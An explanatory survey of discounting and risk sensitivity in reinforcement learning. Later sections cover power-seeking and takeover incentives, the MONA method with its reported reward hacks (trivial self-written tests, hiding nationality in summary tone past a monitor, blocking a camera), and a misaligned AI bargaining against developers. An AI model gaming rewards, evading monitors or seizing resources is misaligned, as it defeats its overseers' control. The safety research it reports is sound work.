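An agent can therefore learn ordinary values for many discount factors at once and combine them into a hyperbolically discounted value. Computing this exactly would require infinitely many discount factors, so their agent approximated it with a weighted sum over a limited set. A single neural network supplied the features, and each discount factor needed only a small extra output layer.

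The first experiment used a simple world where the agent makes one decision, which path to follow. Path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths give more reward but expose the agent to any danger for longer. The agent trained with hyperbolic discounting and no danger. It was then tested on undiscounted reward in a world with a hidden hazard that differed in each episode. The discounting in the agent's internal utility thus served as a substitute for a risk that was absent from training.

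With the right k, 0.05, the agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 or more with a single γ. An agent with γ at 0.975 picked the best path but misjudged the paths' values. For example, it would value the 16-step path at 2.67, when its true value was 2.22. Such errors would lead to bad choices if the best path were closed.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrank or disappeared when its beliefs about the hazards were wrong. Halving k raised its error to 0.814, worse than that of the best single γ. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution, its error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

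Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, the agent that Taïga and colleagues also used, and tested it on 19 Atari games, where it improved the score on 14. But another version, which learned values for many discount factors while still acting on a single exponential one, did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come from giving the network more to predict, not from hyperbolic preferences. This fits with Fedus and colleagues' expectation that hyperbolic discounting helps only when the hazard is uncertain and the agent has to choose between small early rewards and large late ones.

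### Preference, task or tuning knob

People who work on sequential decisions disagree about what γ represents. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), economists try to infer people's objectives from data, while engineers usually take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it.

In economics, a discount factor describes a preference. Paul Samuelson introduced discounted utility in 1937, and in 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms about how a rational person ranks streams of consumption. One axiom, stationarity, requires that if two streams have the same consumption in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest one period earlier does not change their ranking.

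The usual definition of an MDP makes γ part of the task. Under the hazard-rate argument, this has a literal meaning, because γ can be the probability that the task continues for another step. Martha White's 2017 formalism lets the discount vary between transitions, so a single discount value can mark where one task ends and another begins.

Many engineers instead treat γ as a setting to adjust until the agent learns well. Fedus and colleagues note that γ affects how stable learning is, and that some researchers change it during training or let the system learn it. A low γ can also help an agent whose model of the world is poor, because planning far ahead with a bad model compounds its errors. Burda and colleagues gave their agent separate discount factors for novelty and game points to adjust the learning process, not to describe anyone's preferences.

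These views differ in what would make a value of γ wrong. If γ represents a preference, it is wrong if it misdescribes what someone wants. If it is part of the task, it is wrong if, for example, the agent is more likely to survive than γ implies. If it is a tuning parameter, it is wrong only if another value leads to a better external score. Problems arise when a designer picks γ to improve that score and then treats the result as a statement of what the agent ought to value.

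### What rationality requires

Pitis asks whether a rational agent has to discount at a fixed rate at all. The objects of preference in this argument are *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that the state includes everything in the past that matters to the agent's preferences, and then sets out seven axioms:

1. If the agent prefers A to B, it doesn't also prefer B to A.
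2. If it doesn't prefer A to B, and doesn't prefer B to C, it doesn't prefer A to C.
3. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
4. If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
5. It is indifferent between two policies that differ only in situations that will never arise.
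6. If it prefers one plan to another before taking its next action, it still does once it has taken the action, before it sees the outcome.
7. Following a plan for a very long time and then switching to another is worth nearly the same as following the first plan forever.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee that a utility function exists. The sixth then does most of the work. It means that the agent's utilities before and after an action have to rank all later plans in the same way, including gambles between plans. Two utility functions that do this can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant acts as the reward for the action, and the multiplier acts as the discount:

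utility now = reward(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility from the next state

This looks like the Bellman equation, except that Γ can depend on the state and the action. It can also exceed 1, which gives more weight to what follows the action. The seventh axiom only requires that the weight on the far future eventually shrinks. For example, if an agent repeats a two-step loop with multipliers of 1.25 and 0.5, each circuit multiplies later utility by 0.625.

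Strotz's result concerns discounts that depend only on delay, so it doesn't contradict this. An agent with a variable Γ can still keep to its plans.

Pitis illustrates the need for a variable discount with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. If an MDP with a fixed γ of 0.9 matches the utilities of the high path and those four routes, it must give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed γ works either.

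Two economists, Meyer and Epstein, had earlier derived similar formulas but concluded that the discount can never exceed 1. They assumed that every sequence of actions has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same action forever, and a discount above 1 would make that sequence's utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that many such sequences can't happen. In chess, for example, a player can't repeat the same opening move forever, so a chess program's utility function doesn't need to cover that sequence.

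Another of Pitis's theorems gives some support for using a fixed γ. For any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the same values as the agent's true utility, both for the best policy and for policies that depart from it for a single action. The values of other policies need not match, so the fixed-γ version may rank them in the wrong order. This matters because real agents seldom find the best policy. Pitis ran no experiments and so left open whether a variable discount improves performance.

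### Far-sighted agents and power

The axioms rule out some ways of discounting but don't fix how far ahead an agent should look, and that choice affects how much it gains from acquiring power. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step. It could instead spend ten steps earning nothing while it takes control of more machines, and then earn 2 per step forever. With γ at 0.9, carrying on is worth 10 and the takeover about 7. With γ at 0.99, carrying on is worth 100 and the takeover about 181. The takeover is the better option once γ exceeds about 0.93.

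*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes the general argument. It measures an agent's power, roughly, as how well the agent could do on average across many possible reward functions, and proves that keeping options open tends to increase power and to be optimal. The result holds for every γ from 0 to 1, so lowering γ doesn't remove the tendency. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that lowering γ changes the kind of power that agents gather, with short-sighted agents favouring power they can use soon. In the example above, a takeover that needed only one step would be worthwhile for any γ above 0.5.

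The argument is also about "most reward functions", which are not the same as the reward functions that designers choose or the values that agents end up with after training. It still gives designers a reason to decide deliberately whether to use a long horizon.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose lowering γ to 0 to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer wouldn't want. They are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action is useful only because it sets up a later one. Human supervisors may be unable to recognise such a plan.

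MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the immediate reward but replaces the discounted value of the next state, which an ordinary agent learns from what happens later:

score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing the consequences. When γ is low, the can-collecting robot waits forever on a low battery. But if its overseer understands batteries and gives recharging a higher approval than the reward of 1 for waiting, the robot recharges even when γ is 0. The robot relies on the overseer's foresight, so it learns only the long-term plans that make sense to the overseer.

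MONA's approval term is designed to include an action's later value in its reward. Marklund and colleagues showed that mixing the two can be disastrous for a far-sighted agent, but the MONA agent's short horizon makes it safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

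They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, scored highly on them and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.
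- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. The MONA version did about as well as possible without using nationality.
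- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the size of the last effect from the released results of a neural-network version. The reward hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA.

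### What short sight costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognize the plan as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained for approval would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, almost by definition, and advise against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

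Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. The agent then counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores all later ones, whereas a small γ still gives later rewards some weight. In the box-pushing world, longer horizons helped the agent complete the task, but horizons that were too long led it to block the camera. When noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons still produced good behaviour without hacking.

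The method depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent soon learned to pass nationality on to the frozen copy, so the hacking came back. Approval has to be based on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, because approval based on results restores the incentives of ordinary training.

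Exact approval of the kind used in the box-pushing world is rarely available in practice. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the best run with this model, the agent didn't hack, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Much of that gap may be due to short training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiments about a million, so it isn't yet clear how much of the gap comes from using learned approval.

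MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Training for immediate reward does not guarantee a short-sighted agent either. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs, and Richard Ngo has argued that a system trained this way could learn to pursue longer-term aims of its own. MONA removes one incentive to plan hacks, but an agent could have learned to plan them elsewhere.

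### Time preference in language models

A language model's answers to questions about delayed money are evidence of how it trades off present and future when it makes or recommends a choice, but they don't reveal the discount factor γ used in its training.

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. Each question appeared 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. The study then found the annual interest rate, from 0% to 20%, that best matched each model's choices, and measured how closely the choices followed it. It also told the models which rate to use, to check that they could apply one. For one-year delays, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a lower implied interest rate than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose more consistently.

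*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discounting in language models with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. Fitting a hyperbola to the answers gave a discount rate k below 0.005 for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people. With delays measured in days, a delayed sum loses half its value after about 77 days for a person and after more than 200 for a model. Asking the models to reason step by step made a small one (4 billion parameters) less patient and a larger one (8 billion) more patient, which suggests that k is not a stable trait.

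Researchers also disagree about whether a hyperbola is the right curve. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted one to models' choices in 217 settings and judged their discounting to be much more irrational than rational. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that discounting is closer to a hyperbola in models that score higher on a test of general knowledge. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports no consistent pattern in most of the models it tested, including several designed to reason at length. Their willingness to wait didn't reliably rise when the later reward was larger or came sooner. A fitted k means little for such a model, because the fitting procedure returns a number whether or not the choices follow the curve.

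Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a simpler test of whether models take time into account. In 960 prompts, they offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, with various deadlines or none. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. With those deadlines, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

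Time preference also shifts easily. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that emphasised the future or the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini chose the later options when the prompt favoured the future, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. At the most effective layer, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse.

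## How risk sensitivity enters the objective

A risk attitude determines how much an uncertain reward counts, just as discounting determines how much a late one counts. In the formula for internal utility, ρ sets the risk attitude. The usual choice for ρ is the mean, which gives an even chance of 100 or 0 a value of 50. A *risk-averse* agent would accept some certain amount below 50 in place of that gamble, while a *risk-seeking* agent would require more than 50. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the certain amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble.

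A designer can also leave ρ as the mean and put the caution into the rewards, for example as a large penalty for accidents, but the right size of penalty is easy to misjudge. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, it would have been acceptable for a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

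### Known chances and ignorance

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 100 whenever a coin lands heads. One coin is fair. Another always lands the same way, but the agent considers heads and tails equally likely. For a single toss, the two coins offer the same gamble, so every formula below gives them the same value. Over ten tosses, both have a mean total of 500, but the fair coin usually gives a total close to that, while the other gives either 1,000 or nothing. The average over the worst half of outcomes is about 377 for the fair coin and 0 for the other.

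The risk from the fair coin is aleatoric, and the risk from the unknown coin is epistemic. The agent can eliminate the epistemic risk with one toss. If it can stop after that toss, the unknown coin is the better one to try. An agent that simply dislikes a wide spread of outcomes might never toss it.

The algorithms in this section mostly deal with aleatoric risk. They learn the distribution of returns that a policy produces in one environment, then apply a risk-averse criterion to that distribution. If the agent has seen too few returns, the learned distribution may be wrong, and applying a risk-averse criterion doesn't correct the error.

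### A curved utility of return

The classic approach applies a utility function to the total return and maximises the average utility. If the function flattens out as the return grows, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. *Exponential utility*, u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), is a common choice, and a larger a means more aversion to risk. For a random return W, its certainty equivalent is

value = −(1/a) ln 𝔼[e^(−aW)]

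For an even chance of 100 or 0 and a = 0.01, the average of e^(−aW) is 0.684, so the gamble is worth −100 × ln 0.684, or about 38. An agent that plays repeatedly can learn this by keeping a running average M, with a learning rate η:

M ← M + η(e^(−aW) − M)

Adding 1,000 to both outcomes raises the value by 1,000, so an agent's past winnings don't affect its choices, but the size of the stakes does. With a = 0.01, an even chance of a prize or nothing is never worth more than about 69, however large the prize.

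For decisions over many steps, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use a modified Bellman equation, where s′ is the next state:

U(s) = r − (γ/a) ln 𝔼[e^(−aU(s′))]

They prove that this equation has exactly one solution for each policy, and that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it leads to the best one. Learning from experience is harder because one rare, very low return can dominate the running average. With a = 0.01, for example, a return of −2,000 contributes e^20, or about 485 million. A single sampled next state also gives a biased estimate, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

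Their algorithm avoids both problems by learning a model of the next state and using it to approximate the logarithmic term. The drawback is that once the model matches the real transitions, the algorithm in effect learns ordinary expected values from a reward adjusted for how unpredictable the next state is. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but it is loose for a far-sighted agent. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 99 times the largest single-step error. They report that the method is nonetheless competitive with established ones in small discrete environments and on continuous control tasks.

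### A penalty on variance

When a is small, the exponential certainty equivalent is close to

mean − (a/2) × variance

The gamble has a variance of 2,500, so with a = 0.01 the approximation gives 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, close to the exact 38. With a = 0.1 it gives −75, which is far from the exact value of 6.9 and lower than the worst possible outcome.

Some models use a variance penalty anyway, as the definition of what the agent wants. Balasubramani, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2015), in *A network model of basal ganglia*, do this in a model of a group of brain regions involved in choosing actions. For each action the agent keeps an estimate Q of its value and an estimate h of its risk. In a task with a single step, it updates them after each reward r like this:

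δ = r − Q

Q ← Q + η_Q × δ

h ← h + η_h × (δ² − h)

utility = Q − κ × sign(Q) × h

The paper calls this combination "utility". The weight κ sets how much risk matters, and Balasubramani and colleagues propose that the chemical messenger serotonin controls this weight in the brain. The agent chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher utility. For the gamble, Q settles near 50, every surprise δ is about +50 or −50, and h settles near 2,500. With κ = 0.005, the utility is 37.5.

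The sign(Q) term turns the penalty into a bonus when the expected outcome is a loss. An even chance of losing 100 or nothing has a utility of −37.5, so the agent prefers it to a certain loss of 50. Balasubramani and colleagues include the term because people tend to be risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. But the term also makes utility jump when Q crosses zero. An even chance of gaining 51 or losing 49 has a utility of 1 − 12.5 = −11.5. Lowering both outcomes by 2 raises the utility to +11.5.

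A variance penalty also penalizes unexpectedly high rewards. If the prize in the gamble rises from 100 to 400, the mean rises to 200 but the variance rises to 40,000, and the utility falls from 37.5 to 0. In tasks with several steps, the surprise δ also includes the value of the next state, but h records only the surprises at the current step, so an action that reliably leads to a dangerous state appears safe.

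### An average over the worst outcomes

CVaR averages the return over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 0.8, the worst 80% of the gamble's outcomes consists of the 50% chance of 0 and 30 percentage points of the chance of 100, so the average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100)/0.8 = 37.5. When α = 0.5, the worst outcomes are all 0, so CVaR is 0. When α = 1, CVaR is the mean.

A second way to write CVaR makes it easier to learn. It introduces a target b and penalises any shortfall from it:

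CVaR = max over b of { b + (1/α) × 𝔼[min(W − b, 0)] }

For the gamble with α = 0.8, the best b is 100. The average shortfall is then 50, which gives 100 − 50/0.8 = 37.5. The agent can find b by trial and error. After each return, it raises b by η if the return was at least b, and otherwise lowers it by η × (1/α − 1). With α = 0.8, the steps down are a quarter the size of the steps up, so b settles at the level that separates the worst 80% of returns from the rest.

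CVaR excludes outcomes above that level, so an agent with α = 0.5 would value an even chance of 100 or 0 the same as an even chance of a million or 0. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, call this "Blindness to Success", a term from Greenberg and colleagues. To address it, they use a *spectral risk measure*, a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.5 gives the first gamble a value of 25, and this value rises with the prize.

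### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

An agent can also become risk-averse by learning faster from disappointments than from pleasant surprises:

V ← V + η⁺ × δ if δ is positive

V ← V + η⁻ × δ if δ is negative

Here δ is again the reward minus the estimate V. If η⁺ is 0.03 and η⁻ is 0.05, the estimate for the gamble settles at 37.5, where a win raises it as much as a loss lowers it (0.03 × 62.5 = 0.05 × 37.5). In general, it settles near 100 × η⁺/(η⁺ + η⁻). The agent is risk-seeking if η⁺ is larger than η⁻. The model of Balasubramani and colleagues also has two learning rates, but one is for value and the other for risk.

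This rule takes the least computation of the four because it needs no record of variance and no target. However, the designer can set the risk attitude only indirectly, through the two learning rates, which also determine how quickly the agent adapts. In a longer task, the rule responds to the surprise at each step rather than to the risk in the total return.

With the settings used so far, all four methods value the gamble at about 38. They disagree about other gambles:

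| Gamble | Mean | Exponential utility | Variance penalty | CVaR, worst 80% | Unequal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 0, evenly | 50 | 38 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,100 or 1,000, evenly | 1,050 | 1,038 | 1,037.5 | 1,037.5 | 1,037.5 |
| 400 or 0, evenly | 200 | 67.5 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 10% chance of 500, otherwise 0 | 50 | 10.5 | −62.5 | 0 | 31.3 |

An agent that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), or that learns at different rates from positive and negative prediction errors, values a gamble in proportion to its stakes, so quadrupling every payoff quadruples the gamble's value. An agent with exponential utility becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. A designer who tunes an agent on small gambles therefore needs to know which formula it uses to predict how it will handle large ones.

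### When the agent abandons its plan

In a task with several steps, the designer also has to decide when to apply the risk measure. A *static* risk measure judges the whole return once, from the start. A *nested* one works backwards from the end, replacing what is still to come at each step with its risk-adjusted value:

static: ρ(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

nested: ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …)))

The two are the same if ρ is the mean, but they can lead to different actions if ρ is CVaR. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin for 100 or 0. If it gets 100, the game ends. If it gets 0, it can either take a certain 40 or toss again for 100 or 0. There is no discounting, and ρ is the mean of the worst 80% of outcomes.

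| Choice after losing | Total return | CVaR of the total, from the start | CVaR of what remains, after losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss again | 100 (75%) or 0 (25%) | 68.75 | 37.5 |
| Take the 40 | 100 (50%) or 40 (50%) | 62.5 | 40 |

At the start, the best plan is to toss again after a loss. But if the agent loses and then applies the same measure to what remains, it prefers the 40. The original plan already allowed for this loss, so the agent's preferences are not time-consistent.

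The reversal also shows that CVaR isn't an expected utility. The agent prefers the certain 40 to the second toss when it compares them directly, but its preference flips when each is combined with an even chance of 100. This violates the third of Pitis's axioms.

With a nested measure, the agent sticks to its plan. The measure values the second toss at 37.5, so the agent plans from the start to take the 40 and later does so. In this example, the result is worse both on average (70 instead of 75) and over the worst 80% of total returns. The nested measure is too pessimistic because it adds caution at every step. CVaR over the worst 80% raises the probability of each loss from 50% to 62.5%, so applying it twice raises the probability of losing both tosses from 25% to 39%.

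A nested value is also harder to interpret than a static one. A static CVaR of 68.75 means that the agent earns 68.75 on average over the worst 80% of occasions. The nested value of tossing again is about 60.9, which is not the average over any obvious part of the total returns.

The choice between static and nested risk measures is hard to avoid. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, cite a proof that every time-consistent risk measure has the nested form under three mild conditions: zero costs carry zero risk, higher costs never lower the risk, and a cost the agent already knows is simply added to the risk. Exponential utility without discounting is both static and nested. With a = 0.01, the agent prefers the 40 at the start (65.6 against 64.3) and still prefers it after losing (40 against 38). With discounting,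 the static and nested versions differ, although Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the difference approaches zero as a does.

Many programs use a third method, in which they learn the distribution of returns and reapply the risk measure each time they choose an action. Moghimi and Ku, citing Lim and Malik, warn that the resulting policies may not be optimal under either the static or the nested measure.

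### Adding the reward so far to the state

An agent can follow the best static plan if it remembers how much it has already earned. The second formula for CVaR shows why. In the two-toss game the best target b is 100, so after losing the first toss the agent still needs 100. Taking the 40 would leave it 60 short for certain, while tossing again would leave it 50 short on average, so it tosses again as planned.

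Once b is fixed, the agent maximises the expected utility of its total reward W, where the utility is min(W − b, 0). The usual Bellman methods work as long as the state includes the reward so far. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method for CVaR in 2011. The agent's apparent attitude to risk changes as reward accumulates. When it is far below the target b, it maximises only its average total, and an observer may think it is gambling to win back losses. When it is safely above the target, it has no reason to gamble.

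Moghimi and Ku calculate these shifting attitudes for spectral risk measures. In one of their examples, the agent starts out concerned mainly with the worst 40% of outcomes. After a poor first step, it acts as if concerned with the worst 50%, and after a good one, with the worst 25%. The agent becomes more careful after a good step because fewer of its remaining outcomes belong to the overall worst 40%.

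Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise the method and call the running total the *stock*. It starts at −b, and at each step the agent adds the new reward and divides by γ to allow for discounting. Their algorithm, a form of *distributional dynamic programming*, learns the whole distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock. Other utility functions allow other goals. For example, if the goal is a final stock as close to zero as possible, an agent that starts at −3 will collect exactly three apples.

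One test of CVaR used a small grid with two exits. The safe exit gave a reward of 1. The risky exit gave 3 and was better on average, but reaching it meant crossing squares that gave a reward of -2 half the time. The agent took the safe exit at risk-averse settings and headed for the risky one more often as CVaR approached the mean return. It needed no retraining between settings, since changing the risk level only changes the starting stock.

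Sometimes, though, the agent earned nothing, which is a poor result at any risk level. Errors in its estimates could make all actions look equally good, in which case it moved at random. Repeated division by γ also made its negative stock more and more negative, until no possible reward could offset it.

Adding stock also gives the agent many more situations to learn about. When an agent was trained to finish the game *Pong* with particular scores, random starting stocks didn't provide enough variety, so its past experience had to be relabeled with different stocks. Relabeling is valid when the stock doesn't affect the game, because a move then has the same consequences whatever the agent has earned. The agent came close to most of the target scores, but averaged only 2.26 when the target was 4.

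The method can also make an agent seek risk, by averaging over the best outcomes instead of the worst. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest using it for scientific searches where one exceptional result matters and failures can be discarded, such as AlphaTensor's search for faster ways to multiply matrices. In another grid, the safest path gave a total reward of about 3. The riskiest averaged 2.25, with a one in eight chance of 4.5. At its most risk-seeking, the agent reached 4.5 about one time in eight. It rarely ended with nothing, because once an early failure put 4.5 out of reach, it moved at random and usually crossed some safe squares.

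### What caution costs

Recent papers often test risk-sensitive agents on simulated trading. In these simulations, an asset's price tends to return to its usual level, so the agent can profit by buying low and selling high, but it may lose money if the price moves further away first. Moghimi and Ku compared agents trained on different objectives in such a task. The last agent in the table applies CVaR afresh at each choice, and the others use static risk measures.

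| Training objective | Mean return | Average of worst half | Average of worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Half mean, half CVaR of worst fifth | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |
| CVaR of worst fifth, afresh at each step | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |

Training only on the worst fifth of returns (pure CVaR) removed most of the loss there but reduced the agent's mean return by 61%. It improved the worst fifth by 1.15 and lowered the mean by 0.87. The mixed objective improved the worst fifth by 0.68 and lowered the mean by 0.32, a larger improvement for each unit of mean return lost. The agent that applied CVaR afresh at each step did about as well in the worst fifth as the static CVaR agent, but its mean return was lower.

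In a follow-up paper, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) extended the method to continuous actions and to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. The same comparison gave a similar result in trading, where their static agent matched a step-by-step agent on the worst fifth of returns and had a higher average return.

Results were much noisier in a game where the agent has to land a spacecraft in gusty wind. In *Beyond CVaR*, the agent trained on the worst fifth averaged −13.5 over that fifth, worse than the −8.1 of the same algorithm trained on the mean. This may be because an agent that ignores its successes has less to learn from. The mixed objective did best, with −2.9 over the worst fifth and a mean of 31.7, close to the 32.7 of a standard risk-neutral agent. The ranking is uncertain, because each agent had only five training runs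 and the results for the worst fifth varied by around 12 to 23 points between runs.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) extends the adjustable target beyond CVaR to any risk measure that an agent can calculate by choosing the best value of one extra number. That number is b for CVaR and the mean for variance, since the average squared distance is smallest when measured from the mean. The agent learns a policy for many values of the number, using the running total as part of its state, and then picks the best value.

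They also compared static agents with nested ones, in a trading task with five periods and 300,000 simulated runs:

| Training objective | Mean profit | Average loss in worst fifth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.524 | 0.253 | 0.523 |
| Static CVaR, worst 20% | 0.261 | 0.215 | 0.149 |
| Nested CVaR, worst 20% | 0.256 | 0.251 | 0.335 |
| Static CVaR, worst 40% | 0.395 | 0.225 | 0.301 |
| Nested CVaR, worst 40% | 0.422 | 0.224 | 0.463 |
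| Variance alone | −0.094 | 0.331 | 0.030 |

The static agents did best by the measures they had trained on, as Han and colleagues stress, but at a large cost in profit. Static CVaR over the worst 20% halved the mean profit and reduced the loss in the worst fifth by only 15%. At the same setting, the nested agent also lost half its profit and hardly reduced that loss. The milder nested agent limited the loss almost as well as the strictest static one and kept 81% of the profit. In practice, the degree of caution may matter more than the kind of measure.

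The agent in the last row, which minimised only variance, had by far the steadiest results, but it lost money on average and had the largest losses in the worst fifth.

Nested measures are difficult to use because the agent must estimate the risk of each transition from samples. Ruszczyński and Zhang simplify this by drawing a small batch of next states and mixing their average with the worst of them. With two draws from the usual gamble, the worse one is 100 only if both are, so it averages 25. An equal mixture of 25 and the mean of 50 is 37.5, which the agent can estimate without bias from only two samples. But their guarantee on how quickly the agent learns weakens rapidly in longer tasks, because it includes a factor that doubles with each extra step when the batch size is two and grows faster with larger batches.

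### Agents that run indefinitely

Most of these methods assume that an agent judges a single return. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask what an agent should do if it never stops and its environment keeps changing. A static measure that covers a fixed period leaves out everything afterwards, and one that covers all time would need unlimited memory. They also reject nested measures, arguing that their time consistency stops new observations from changing how the agent ranks its risks.

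That last objection seems too strong. Ruszczyński and Zhang's definition requires an agent to rank one plan as safer than another today only if it would do so in every situation that could come next. The agent can still change its ranking when it finds out which situation it is in. A problem does arise when the environment changes in a way the agent hadn't considered possible, but such a change would mislead any measure based on the agent's predictions.

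Rojas and Lee propose measuring the risk of each step's reward and averaging it over the long run. The agent can estimate this average from a limited stretch of recent experience. They call such measures *ergodic*, a term for processes whose long-run averages don't depend on where they start. In their first demonstration, an agent chose between two states, one with the better average reward and the other with the better CVaR. As they changed the agent's setting from risk-neutral to risk-averse, it moved from the first state to the second. In another demonstration, the rewards changed over time, and the agent kept finding the state with the better CVaR.

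Both demonstrations took place in a very simple world and couldn't reveal a limitation of the risk measure. The measure is applied to each reward separately, so it makes no difference to the agent whether bad steps are spread out or come all at once. A meal every other day would have the same long-run risk as a year of daily meals followed by a year without food, although an animal on the second schedule would starve.

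## The case for and against making AI systems risk-averse

Risk-averse training usually makes an agent cautious about its reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Chaudhary and colleagues did this with language models by applying CVaR to training on human feedback, so that training concentrates on the model's worst answers.

Another idea is to make AI systems cautious about resources, such as money and computing power. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, as a way to limit the harm from an AI that turns out to be *misaligned*, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

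Suppose a misaligned AI wants only to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on paperclips. But if the AI is risk-neutral and has a 50% chance of seizing everything, it will want more than half of everything in return for not trying. If it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will pay, it will want 98%.

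### Where the $394 comes from

Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to approximate exponential utility, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. In their main example, the coefficient of risk aversion is 0.01 per dollar, so the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Utility stays below 1 however rich the AI becomes. At a wealth of $394 it is 0.98, so all the resources in the universe would add only 0.02.

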